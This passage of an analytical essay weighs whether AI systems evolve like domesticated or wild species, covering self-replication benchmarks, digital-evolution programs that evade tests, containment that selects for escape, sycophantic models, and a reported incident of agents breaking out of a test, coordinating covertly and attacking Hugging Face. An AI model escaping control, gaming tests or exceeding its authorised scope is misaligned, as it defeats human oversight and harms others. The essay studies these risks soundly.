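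The Price equation shows how this could happen without anyone choosing disobedience. Suppose the four designs in the earlier example are AI systems, and give each a second score for how easy it is to control:

| Design | Performance | Copies | Control score if unrelated to performance | Control score if performance reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
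| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average before copying | 2.5 | | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average after copying | 3.25 | | 2.5 | 1.75 |

In the last column, developers who selected only for performance would make the systems harder to control, much as Price's prospector collected silver while looking for gold. They could avoid this by also selecting for control, but would have to give up some performance.

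Whether AI fits the last column is an empirical question. Greater intelligence makes it easier for a system to deceive people, but it can also help the system understand what they want. The comparison with cattle shows that past breeding is a poor guarantee of control, but it does not show that every gain in ability makes control harder.

Müller and colleagues add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the system is then released and used a million times, it would cause about ten catastrophes.

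### How containment selects for escape

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warn that, similarly, any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AI escape that control.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI agent exist, and 100 of them have a trait that hides them from a program that finds and deletes such copies. One search deletes 99.9% of the visible copies, leaving about 1,000 of them and all 100 hidden ones, so hidden copies rise from 0.01% of the total to 9%. If the survivors multiply back to a million, pass on their traits, and face another search, the hidden share reaches 99%. If each search deleted only half the visible copies, the hidden share would be about 0.04% after two rounds.

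So strong but imperfect control selects for escape more strongly than weak control does. But it also leaves far fewer copies, and it works best when it starts early. If only 1,000 copies exist when the searches begin, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hidden, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is hidden.

Doctors treat some infections with several drugs at once because a microbe that resists one will rarely resist the others too. Likewise, if two checks are independent and one AI copy in 10,000 can evade each, only one in 100 million can evade both. Hendrycks's case for using many protections depends on the same logic. But one general skill could defeat several checks. An AI that is good at deceiving people might fool both the person reading its reports and the person investigating a missing copy.

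A self-copying AI wouldn't need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research add that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually take resources that people need to survive. The rabies example shows that a replicator can exploit a more intelligent species, but the virus evolved in hosts that couldn't study it or make a vaccine.

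Müller and colleagues recommend restricting replication, treating variants of AI models like genetic material, and changing selection so that it disfavours deception. According to the institute's article, human control of reproduction would have to be centralised and "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators first need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system is evolvable enough to restrict. It is unclear, for example, whether a company is still a breeder if it lets agents launch copies of themselves and checks the records once a month.

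### Parasites in closed worlds

Researchers have watched programs evolve without being given a goal. Around 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer full of self-copying programs. He started with a program of 80 instructions, and random changes produced variation. The programs competed for memory and processing time.

Parasites soon appeared. Some had only 45 instructions because they had lost the part that does the copying. They ran a neighbour's copying code instead, and being short made them quick to copy. Some hosts became resistant. Others evolved to take over a parasite's processing time when it tried to use their code, and used it to copy themselves.

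*Digital Evolution* recounts how Tierra inspired the physicist Chris Adami to develop Avida for controlled experiments like those biologists run on bacteria. An Avida program copies itself one instruction at a time, and errors sometimes replace the right instruction with a random one. Experimenters can also give programs more processing time as a reward for performing calculations. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which a population evolved a way of counting its steps, although counting was only indirectly related to success.

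"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes another Avida experiment that more closely resembles the problem of imperfect containment. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to prevent programs from getting faster at copying themselves. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved to detect them and stop copying. Ofria varied the inputs, but programs evolved to use their speed-boosting calculations only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

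### Copying that nobody programmed

Ray and Adami started their worlds with programs that could already copy themselves. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. In each round, every program had a one-in-64 chance of getting a new random byte. The system then joined selected programs in pairs and ran the combined code. A program copied itself only if its code happened to write its own bytes over its partner's.

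Cicala and colleagues divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate, though they did not set copying as a goal. Passing a test on three inputs raised a program's chance of selection from 30% to as much as 100%.

Over a million rounds, the programs evolved to copy themselves and solve tasks. The first successful copiers used nearly all their bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve tasks, and fewer tasks were solved. More compact copiers later took over because they survived mutations better. They also had room for arithmetic, and the tasks sped up their takeover. So the experimenters' tasks influenced the result but didn't prevent programs that couldn't solve them from spreading first.

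Cicala and colleagues also penalised programs for taking too long on the test. Programs then began stopping as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some stopped early only during the test. They could tell the test from an ordinary pairing because one storage location held the test input, which was usually above zero, during the test and always held zero otherwise. This was harmless, but it shows that a 32-byte program can behave differently when experimenters are testing it.

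The experiment gives some support to the argument about borrowed parts. Programs in separate groups occasionally paired up and could exchange code. Without these exchanges, the groups solved only the simplest, linear tasks, although too many exchanges hindered the harder ones. But the system solved more of the harder tasks when Cicala and colleagues made it do the copying than when programs had to copy themselves. People who only want good solutions may therefore have a practical reason to keep control of reproduction.

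### From 32 bytes to large models

*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* points out that such programs really evolve rather than merely simulate evolution. They are good evidence that selection can produce parasites and ways of evading tests without any intelligence, but much weaker evidence about how likely large AI models are to enter an ecosystem. The experimenters had already supplied one, in which adjacent memory was available and the system ran any code there.

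A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 60 billion times as much space as one of Cicala and colleagues' programs. To run a copy, someone has to provide expensive computers, or the model has to obtain them without permission. Large models also go through far fewer generations. A developer that released a new model every two months would need more than 160,000 years to produce a million generations. But a large model can reason about how to evade a test, whereas Ofria's programs could evade one only after the right mutations occurred.

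The instructions, notes and code that agents use are closer in size to the programs in these experiments. Agents can easily edit and copy them. All the inherited changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine were in code of this kind. A note that led agents to pass it on, like a chain letter, could spread among millions of them without any change to the underlying model.

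## The case that AI is domesticated

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks overlooks how much difference it makes that people decide which large AI models to keep. Nobody decided which programs to keep in Tierra, and parasites soon appeared among them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses this broad sense of "natural selection" to show that AI is evolving, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and owners often kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people. In many breeds the result is the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks, like Godfrey-Smith, thinks the distinction between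 natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think any forecast of which traits will spread depends on it.

They also place AI far from the clearest cases of natural selection in Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian space. Developers make new variants on purpose, often in large leaps, and companies copy ideas from one another, so AI lineages mix. They argue that people's choice of which systems to keep matters even more than how people invent them. If people kept only docile systems, docility would spread even if every variant arose by accident.

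Their criterion for domestication is that people control reproduction. By this criterion, house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. GPT-4 meets it, because OpenAI's staff, not GPT-4, decided to build GPT-5. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that domestic species are those under human control. They say domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. It is therefore safer to base forecasts on who decides which AI systems get copied than on whether the word "domesticated" applies.

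Domesticated animals can still be dangerous. Breeders have selected some fighting dogs for viciousness, and an army that kept only its deadliest AI systems would be domesticating them in the same sense. Boudry and Friederich argue only against the idea that competition will give AI a drive for survival and dominance that nobody selected for.

### Safety in a competitive market

Hendrycks expects competition to override developers' good intentions. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition favors whatever customers, courts and regulators reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because an airline with a bad record loses passengers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit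 of energy generated, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

An airline passenger risks dying in a crash, though, whereas a company whose AI agent breaks the law may profit while other people are harmed. AI is also harder to regulate. Engineers can list the ways a reactor core might overheat, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Boudry and Friederich raise this difficulty and answer that wide use will also bring many kinds of tests and rules. They see no reason why these pressures together would favour selfishness. They may be right about an instinct for survival, but their answer is less reassuring about cheating, which can be profitable in almost any business.

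### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler independently reached a similar conclusion in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) by considering how developers build AI. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that dies leaves no more offspring, so all of animals' mental abilities evolved in bodies that had to survive. Training, by contrast, selects weights that reduce a network's errors, while researchers select designs, data and training procedures that produce useful systems. Neither process normally rewards a system for keeping itself running. Developers can delete a model and reuse what worked in the next one.

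Drexler also doubts that there is always a single system to preserve. An AI product may call on dozens of models for one task and leave none of them running afterwards. He expects AI systems to have what he calls responsive agency by default, meaning they act when someone gives them a task or role. He compares their development to the breeding of dogs and cattle.

However, selection sometimes acts on whole models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Some had grown attached to its warm and flattering manner, and their attachment kept it in use even though the model had no wish to survive.

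Drexler worries most that AI that succeeds at pleasing people could damage their judgement and independence, much as social media algorithms that maximise engagement have produced addiction and polarisation. He also lists ways AI might come to act as if it wanted to survive, including imitation of human writing, reinforcement learning and commercial pressure. He considers these risks manageable because they depend on particular conditions and design choices.

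### Tame foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia that tests whether selecting for docility produces docile animals. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. Once a month, starting when the pups were a month old, an experimenter offered each one food while trying to stroke it. The researchers then bred from the tamest, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any lasting change in behaviour would be inherited.

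Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported the results in *American Scientist* in 1999. By the sixth generation, the researchers needed a new top category for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. These pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more aggressive, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

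Belyaev's foxes changed in other ways too. From about the eighth generation some had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and later some had shorter legs or misaligned jaws. Nobody had selected for these traits. Belyaev thought the genes that made foxes calm also affected how their bodies developed.

A 2020 paper by Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and others, "The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome", cast doubt on this explanation. It traced the founding stock to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes there, some with white patches. Some of the side effects may therefore have been present from the start and become common by chance in a small population. Trut and colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were very different from theirs. Both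 sides accept that selection made the Siberian foxes tamer, but if the founders were already partly tame, the experiment is weaker evidence of how quickly people could tame a wild species.

The experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's main claim, since strong selection for docility produced docile foxes within a few decades. But Belyaev's team selected for almost nothing else, while AI developers also need systems that perform well. An advanced AI might also work out what a test is for, which no fox could do. The dispute over the founders has a parallel in AI, because developers start with models that have learned to imitate human writing, which contains plenty of ambition and deceit.

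### Thousands of breeders

Müller and colleagues criticised the domestication argument in their April 2026 paper. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay that also appeared in Quillette. He condensed the essay into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July along with a reply from Müller and colleagues.

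One objection is that Boudry and Friederich presume central control over copying. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and pass it on, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. To Müller's group this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that husbandry never had central control either. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through separate and often unconscious decisions. They wanted different things from dogs, so they bred them in many directions, and he thinks a similar variety of aims makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

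This argument is persuasive for traits on which users' preferences differ. But a trait that helps a system spread regardless of what its users want could become common in every line. For example, an agent that recommended itself to other people would spread both among those who wanted it for coding and among those who wanted it for shopping.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that edits its own code. Müller's group thinks such systems are gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that which agents have offspring depends largely on their results on SWE-bench and Polyglot, tests that people chose.

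Rana and Singh suggest assessing borderline cases like this by asking whether a system can copy itself, whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist, how it produces variants, what selects among them, and what it can reach outside its own environment. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, much as pedigree breeders do. Answering these questions separately would be more informative than a single verdict on whether the system is domesticated, since an agent could copy itself freely while people still chose the tests used to select among its variants.

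### Selection after release

Müller's group adds that selection continues after a developer releases a model. Even if companies select for docility, social media platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and attackers may favour versions that are good at hacking.

The effects of successive stages of selection multiply. Suppose a company is half as likely to release a flattering model as a frank one, but users make three times as many copies of a released model if it is flattering. Flattering models then end up with 1.5 times as many copies as frank ones, even though the company selected against them.

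Boudry accepts that this could do harm but says it is still breeding. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and their wish for profit explains the result without blind evolution. Müller's group had asked who was really in control when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry thinks this is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs.

He is right that human motives explain each choice. But platform owners want attention, users want praise and developers want customers, so together they may produce a result none of them intended. Forecasting that result requires working out the combined effect of the choices at every stage, whether or not the process counts as breeding.

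### Ability and control

Boudry uses chess programs to answer the argument that breeding for intelligence is riskier than breeding for milk. Developers have selected these programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

Chess programs show that ability in one field doesn't automatically bring a wish for power. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and no move can prevent someone from closing it. An agent that can write code, send messages and spend money could take actions that affect whether people can stop it.

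A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI designs vary in performance, *P*, and docility, *D*, each measured on a scale that gives it a variance of 1. The correlation between them is ρ, which is negative if abler systems tend to be harder to control. The number of copies each design leaves rises in proportion to a score, *P* + *wD*, where *w* is the weight developers give to docility. If the copies are exact, then by the Price equation the change in average docility is proportional to

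Cov(D, P + wD) = ρ + w

Docility therefore falls only if *w* is less than −ρ. For chess programs ρ is close to zero, so selecting for strength does not make them less docile. If ρ is −0.5, developers have to give docility at least half as much weight as performance to stop it from falling.

Boudry expects developers to give it a lot of weight. He cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that competition between AI companies has become a race towards better alignment, with newer models scoring better on alignment tests. Müller and colleagues think that usefulness trades off against controllability, meaning ρ is negative, and that this makes breeding more dangerous. Neither side has measured ρ or *w*, and both values could change as AI systems take on new kinds of work.

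### Judging by outward behaviour

Developers also have to judge how docile a system is from its outward behaviour, a limitation that worried Müller and colleagues. In *What Does AI Want?*, a second essay that answers their reply, Boudry says that this was true of nearly all domestication. Dog breeders chose the animals they liked for thousands of years while knowing nothing about genes or embryos. He and Friederich had already conceded in their article that such breeding can go wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

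Farming also provides a less comforting precedent. Rice farmers have long weeded their fields by hand, pulling up any barnyard grass they recognised. They missed the plants that looked most like rice, and so over many generations they unintentionally selected for weeds that resembled the crop.

To extend the model to this case, suppose ability also makes a system better at seeming docile, so that developers observe *D* + *P* when they try to measure *D*. If they give apparent docility the same weight as performance, each design's score becomes *D* + 2*P*. Real docility then changes in proportion to 1 + 2ρ, and apparent docility in proportion to 3 + 3ρ. If ρ is −0.5, these come to 0 and 1.5, so the test results would improve each generation while the systems became no more docile.

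Rinehart's evidence from alignment tests can't rule this out. Tools for reading a network's internal workings might rule it out, if they measured something a capable system couldn't easily fake.

### Real and imitated deception

Müller's group argues that AI models already deceive people despite ordinary safety training, which makes it harder to select the safe ones. Boudry thinks most examples of this deception are imitation. A language model learns to continue human writing, so it will act like a rogue AI in a story about one, just as it will declare its love in a romance. *Instrumental succession* (2026) agrees that models' apparent attempts at self-preservation are more easily explained as imitation of human behaviour than as drives of their own.

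In his second essay, Boudry adds that deception requires someone or something that stands to gain. A moth doesn't know that the pattern on its wings fools predators, but the genes for the pattern become more common when predators are fooled. He says nothing comparable happens to a language model after release, because its spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

That claim is too strong. Hendrycks points out that deception can also be an advantage before release, when raters reward false answers or a faulty system passes its tests. Boudry says companies respond to deception by retraining their models and selecting against it, but they can do this only when they notice the deception.

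Müller and colleagues reply that it makes little difference whether deception evolved or came from training. Either way, they argue, deception gives AI leverage over people, which a system could use to gain further abilities, such as copying itself with changes that later copies inherit. They are right about the immediate danger, because a model that is only playing a fraudster can still empty a bank account if it has the password. Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

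His article with Friederich has a better argument about where deception comes from. An AI that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish, so hiding it can't explain how the AI became selfish. For natural selection to be the cause, deception and dominance would have to build up over many generations without developers managing to select against them, and Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect this. The argument succeeds against an evolutionary explanation of selfishness, but an AI could have a reason to hide any goal its developers would remove, including an unselfish one it picked up in training.

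### If AI went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off if they copied themselves with no breeder supervising them and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Boudry thinks some systems will eventually escape into this state, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

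Domestication would offer limited protection. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, reports that domestication can make them less able to thrive there, but many have still established themselves. AI systems bred for docility might keep much of it at first, but more aggressive variants could spread once people stopped selecting for it.

Boudry cites computer viruses as a precedent for feral AI. Hackers have released new ones for decades, including some that change their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer, so he expects a similar arms race in which people would use docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

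The record suggests that defenders can recover from attacks, although NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017. It is weaker evidence about evolution. In his article with Friederich, Boudry classed most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian because they copy themselves without variation. People write the improvements, so defenders have mostly competed with other programmers rather than with natural selection. The plan to use docile AI in defence also assumes that developers will have made it docile.

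Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. This is generally true of species that evolved together, but feral cats have helped exterminate dozens of species, mostly on islands whose animals had no experience of cats. A parasite also can't survive if it kills every host, whereas an AI that could maintain its own computers would not have that reason to spare people.

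Müller's group appeals to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. From this, the group infers that governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by rejecting a technology. Denmark, for example, suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine because of rare blood clots, which he says Covid itself caused far more often. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Since Müller's group also wants to restrict replication, the disagreement matters more for broader measures with greater downsides.

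### Resistance without selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) says that whether a superintelligent computer should terrify us depends crucially on whether it evolved by natural selection. The joint article by Boudry and Friederich is more careful, and explicitly sets aside instrumental convergence, the argument that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal. If that argument is right, a system pursuing an ordinary goal could resist control even if nothing in its history had selected for survival. Refuting Hendrycks would then remove one reason for alarm, but not this one.

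Critics say this argument assumes too much. Drexler points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about them. *Instrumental succession* says the argument presupposes either existing self-interest or a fixed goal from which a wish to survive could follow. Boudry thinks no current AI has anything like an animal's drives, and says that a language model will do nothing until it receives a request. In reply, readers of his essay cited the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

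People are giving agents increasingly long tasks. An agent that has to keep a website running for a year must deal with crashes, expired passwords and lost connections. If it is good at getting around obstacles, it might treat a technician who wants to shut down its server as one. Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that a system able to finish long tasks behaves as if it wants something, whatever is going on inside it. One participant in the discussion answered that people can devise plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. Another replied that the question was instead whether a system could do such things without wanting anything at all.

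Drexler would avoid the problem by dividing up long projects. Some AI systems would propose plans, people would choose among them, and other systems with limited authority and resources would carry them out. He says this would reduce the risk without eliminating it. Companies would also have to accept delays that they could avoid by handing the whole project to a single agent.

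## Who controls which AI systems are copied

Drexler's precautions, like the domestication argument in general, assume that people decide which AI systems run and for how long. An AI that could copy itself onto other people's computers would take some of those decisions away from them. Researchers have been testing how close current systems are to being able to copy themselves in this way.

### Copying

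The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, started by testing the separate skills a system would need to copy itself. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, a collection of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks include obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting the model up on new computers, and keeping it running there.

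The five models in the study could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves and extract model weights from systems with simple security. They had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of completing a task within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only nine for the hardest versions of the tasks. Ten attempts is generous, because an escaped model might attract attention with its first failure. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

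Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported a success rate of about 60% for leading models on its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023.

AISI says that a model probably needs to be able to do all of these tasks to replicate, but that even this might not be enough. One reason is that the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. A system that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

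In May 2026 another group of researchers tested the whole sequence. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, language models broke into a machine, transferred their own files to it and started a copy that could attack the next machine. But the researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. The test is evidence that models can replicate, but it provides little evidence about whether they would try to without instructions.

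Anthropic published a more ambitious test on 12 October. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether AI could spread through cheap household devices such as television boxes. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. One model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, completed the whole process under simplified conditions. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), reports that GLM-5.2 took over all eight target devices in four of five runs and seven of the eight in the other.

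GLM-5.2 carried out the spreading, but it installed a model with only 8 billion parameters instead of copying itself. Models of that size still struggle to complete the process, and there is no lineage unless the installed model can spread a model in the same way.

The test conditions were also easier than real ones. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* points out that the devices were emulations with no protection at the point of entry, and that Anthropic has not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Matching it on a simplified test would be a big step, but would not show that small models can cope with protected devices.

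Such a replicator would also be slow. A smaller model took between 28 and 51 hours just to get a model running on new hardware, and a larger one took between 71 and 150. In another test, 15 television boxes together ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. The Kimwolf network grew to over two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. A replicator that spread as widely could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would equal that of only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

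Slow replicators can still become numerous. If copies doubled every four days, one copy would become about a million after 80 days. If defenders removed more than half the copies every four days, the population would shrink. But removing that many may be hard when the copies are in household gadgets that nobody checks and there is no central computer to switch off.

The theoretical biologist Alex Washburne, responding to Zhou and Freeman, observes that tools have always replicated, since people copy useful ones. He also cites a rule from ecology that when species compete for the same scarce resource, the one that can survive on the least of it wins. He uses this rule to predict that small, specialised models will win customers, but it would also favour small replicators, because a model that fits on one device needs less hardware than one that takes up 15. But Zhou and Freeman think AI's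 advantage over ordinary malware is that it can work out how to use an unfamiliar device, and smaller models are presumably worse at this, so it isn't obvious what size of model would spread best.

### Family trees

Selection can build on a replicator's improvements only if its copies inherit them. In a small example from Zhou and Freeman's tests, their 9-billion-parameter model passed on notes about what had gone wrong, and the next generation's success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. This resembles Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian evolution, and it happened without any change to the weights.

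Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, has a much larger record of inheritance. Many of its models are fine-tuned, meaning that someone took an existing model and trained it further. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and used the links between them to draw family trees. One tree begins with an IBM model that has 18 direct descendants. Only two of these have descendants of their own, but the tree contains 147 models and spans five generations. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

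Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata labels, such as licence, languages and task. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, as one would expect if they inherit traits. But siblings were usually more like each other than like their parent, which would be unexpected if the changes were random and independent.

Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two of them at random. Each child then shares eight traits with its parent, but two children share only about 6.4 with each other on average. If both children instead change the same two traits in the same way, each still shares eight with its parent, but they share all ten with each other. The families on Hugging Face look more like the second case.

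Changes in individual traits mostly went one way as well. Parent and child had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 pairs. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went down the ranking, and 84% of changes did. The figure would have been about half if changes had gone in both directions equally often. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes by dropping conditions in the original licence. Models also went from supporting many languages to supporting only English, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

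Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations on Hugging Face are fast and directed. They have good evidence that the changes have a direction, but that can happen without anyone aiming at something useful. About 30% of the derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, so some sibling models may look alike because their developers used the same software. Sperber's theory of attraction explains that kind of resemblance at least as well as foresight does. The way developers fine-tune models is better evidence that the changes are directed, since they choose training data to get the behaviour they want.

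The study also examines models' labels, not their behaviour. Two models with identical labels could act quite differently, and a whole family could share a tendency to flatter users or ignore instructions that doesn't appear in the metadata. Researchers could look for such tendencies by giving parent, child and sibling models the same behavioural tests.

The trees also do not show why some models have more descendants than others. The two IBM offspring that had descendants may have performed better than the other 16, or may only have been better known. Some developers merge two or more models into one. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of these comparisons and found that they are much rarer than fine-tuned ones, but dividing the credit for a merged model's success between its parents is as hard as it is for a camera phone.

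### What users keep

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version praised and agreed with people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training, and that this had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its general release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it.

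Users therefore influenced this model twice, first by helping to train it and then by giving OpenAI a reason to release it. They didn't have to want a flattering model to do either, because each user was only rating an answer or choosing between two versions. But ChatGPT's users all get their models from OpenAI, so the company could replace the flattering version for everyone at once, which it couldn't have done with a model that people had downloaded.

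GPT-4o's return in August 2025 is better evidence of users' power, because their protests got OpenAI to reverse its decision to replace the model with GPT-5. About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI also responded to complaints by making it warmer and friendlier, deliberately giving it a trait that users had valued in GPT-4o.

But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users' attachment to the model had kept it available for about six more months, an advantage that a less likeable model wouldn't have had. Still, GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT only as long as OpenAI was willing to run it.

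Developers have less control over the prompts that users post online. In September 2025 Adele Lopez, a writer on the forum LessWrong, described chatbots, most often GPT-4o, that had taken on mystical personas and encouraged users to spread those personas. Users posted prompts that other people could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar persona. These prompts spread like chain letters, and people can edit them before passing them on.

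This is the closest that AI has publicly come to the ecosystem scenario, though people still do the copying. It is also hard to tell how much inheritance was involved. If GPT-4o tended to become mystical in long conversations, many users could have ended up with similar personas independently. The personas would then be an attractor, and the reposted prompts would have made little difference. An experimenter could check by starting some new conversations with a reposted prompt and others with an ordinary prompt of the same length. If the persona appeared equally often in both groups, the reposted prompt would not be transmitting it.

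### What developers keep

The clearest recent case of a developer selecting for docility is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI held back a model that it could have sold. Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to do this, and it counts against the idea that competition always overrides developers' intentions. But a dog breeder may still breed from an animal they don't sell. Similarly, OpenAI could reuse the withheld model's weights, training data or methods in its next model, which might inherit the problem if one of those caused it.

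OpenAI's agents had already gone far beyond their instructions in July, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. The report found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

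This is strong evidence that AI agents can act together without permission, and it should worry anyone who relies on keeping them apart. It is much weaker evidence of natural selection, which would require an inherited difference that affected how many successors the agents had. The agents were taking a test, which, unlike training, doesn't change a model's weights. The 700 agents that joined the attack were already running when it spread to them, so they weren't offspring of the first few.

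The messages are better candidates. Some wordings could have left more copies than others if they persuaded more agents to repeat them. Checking this would require working out which messages derived from which, and whether their wording caused some to be copied more. We can't determine either from the total number of messages.

The break-in could still have affected which systems people copied later. If nobody had noticed it, a high score might have helped the model get approved for release. Developers who then trained later models on records of high-scoring runs would have taught them to break in too. Because people discovered the break-in, OpenAI had a reason to select against the behaviour instead. The effect of such an incident therefore depends a great deal on whether people find out about it.

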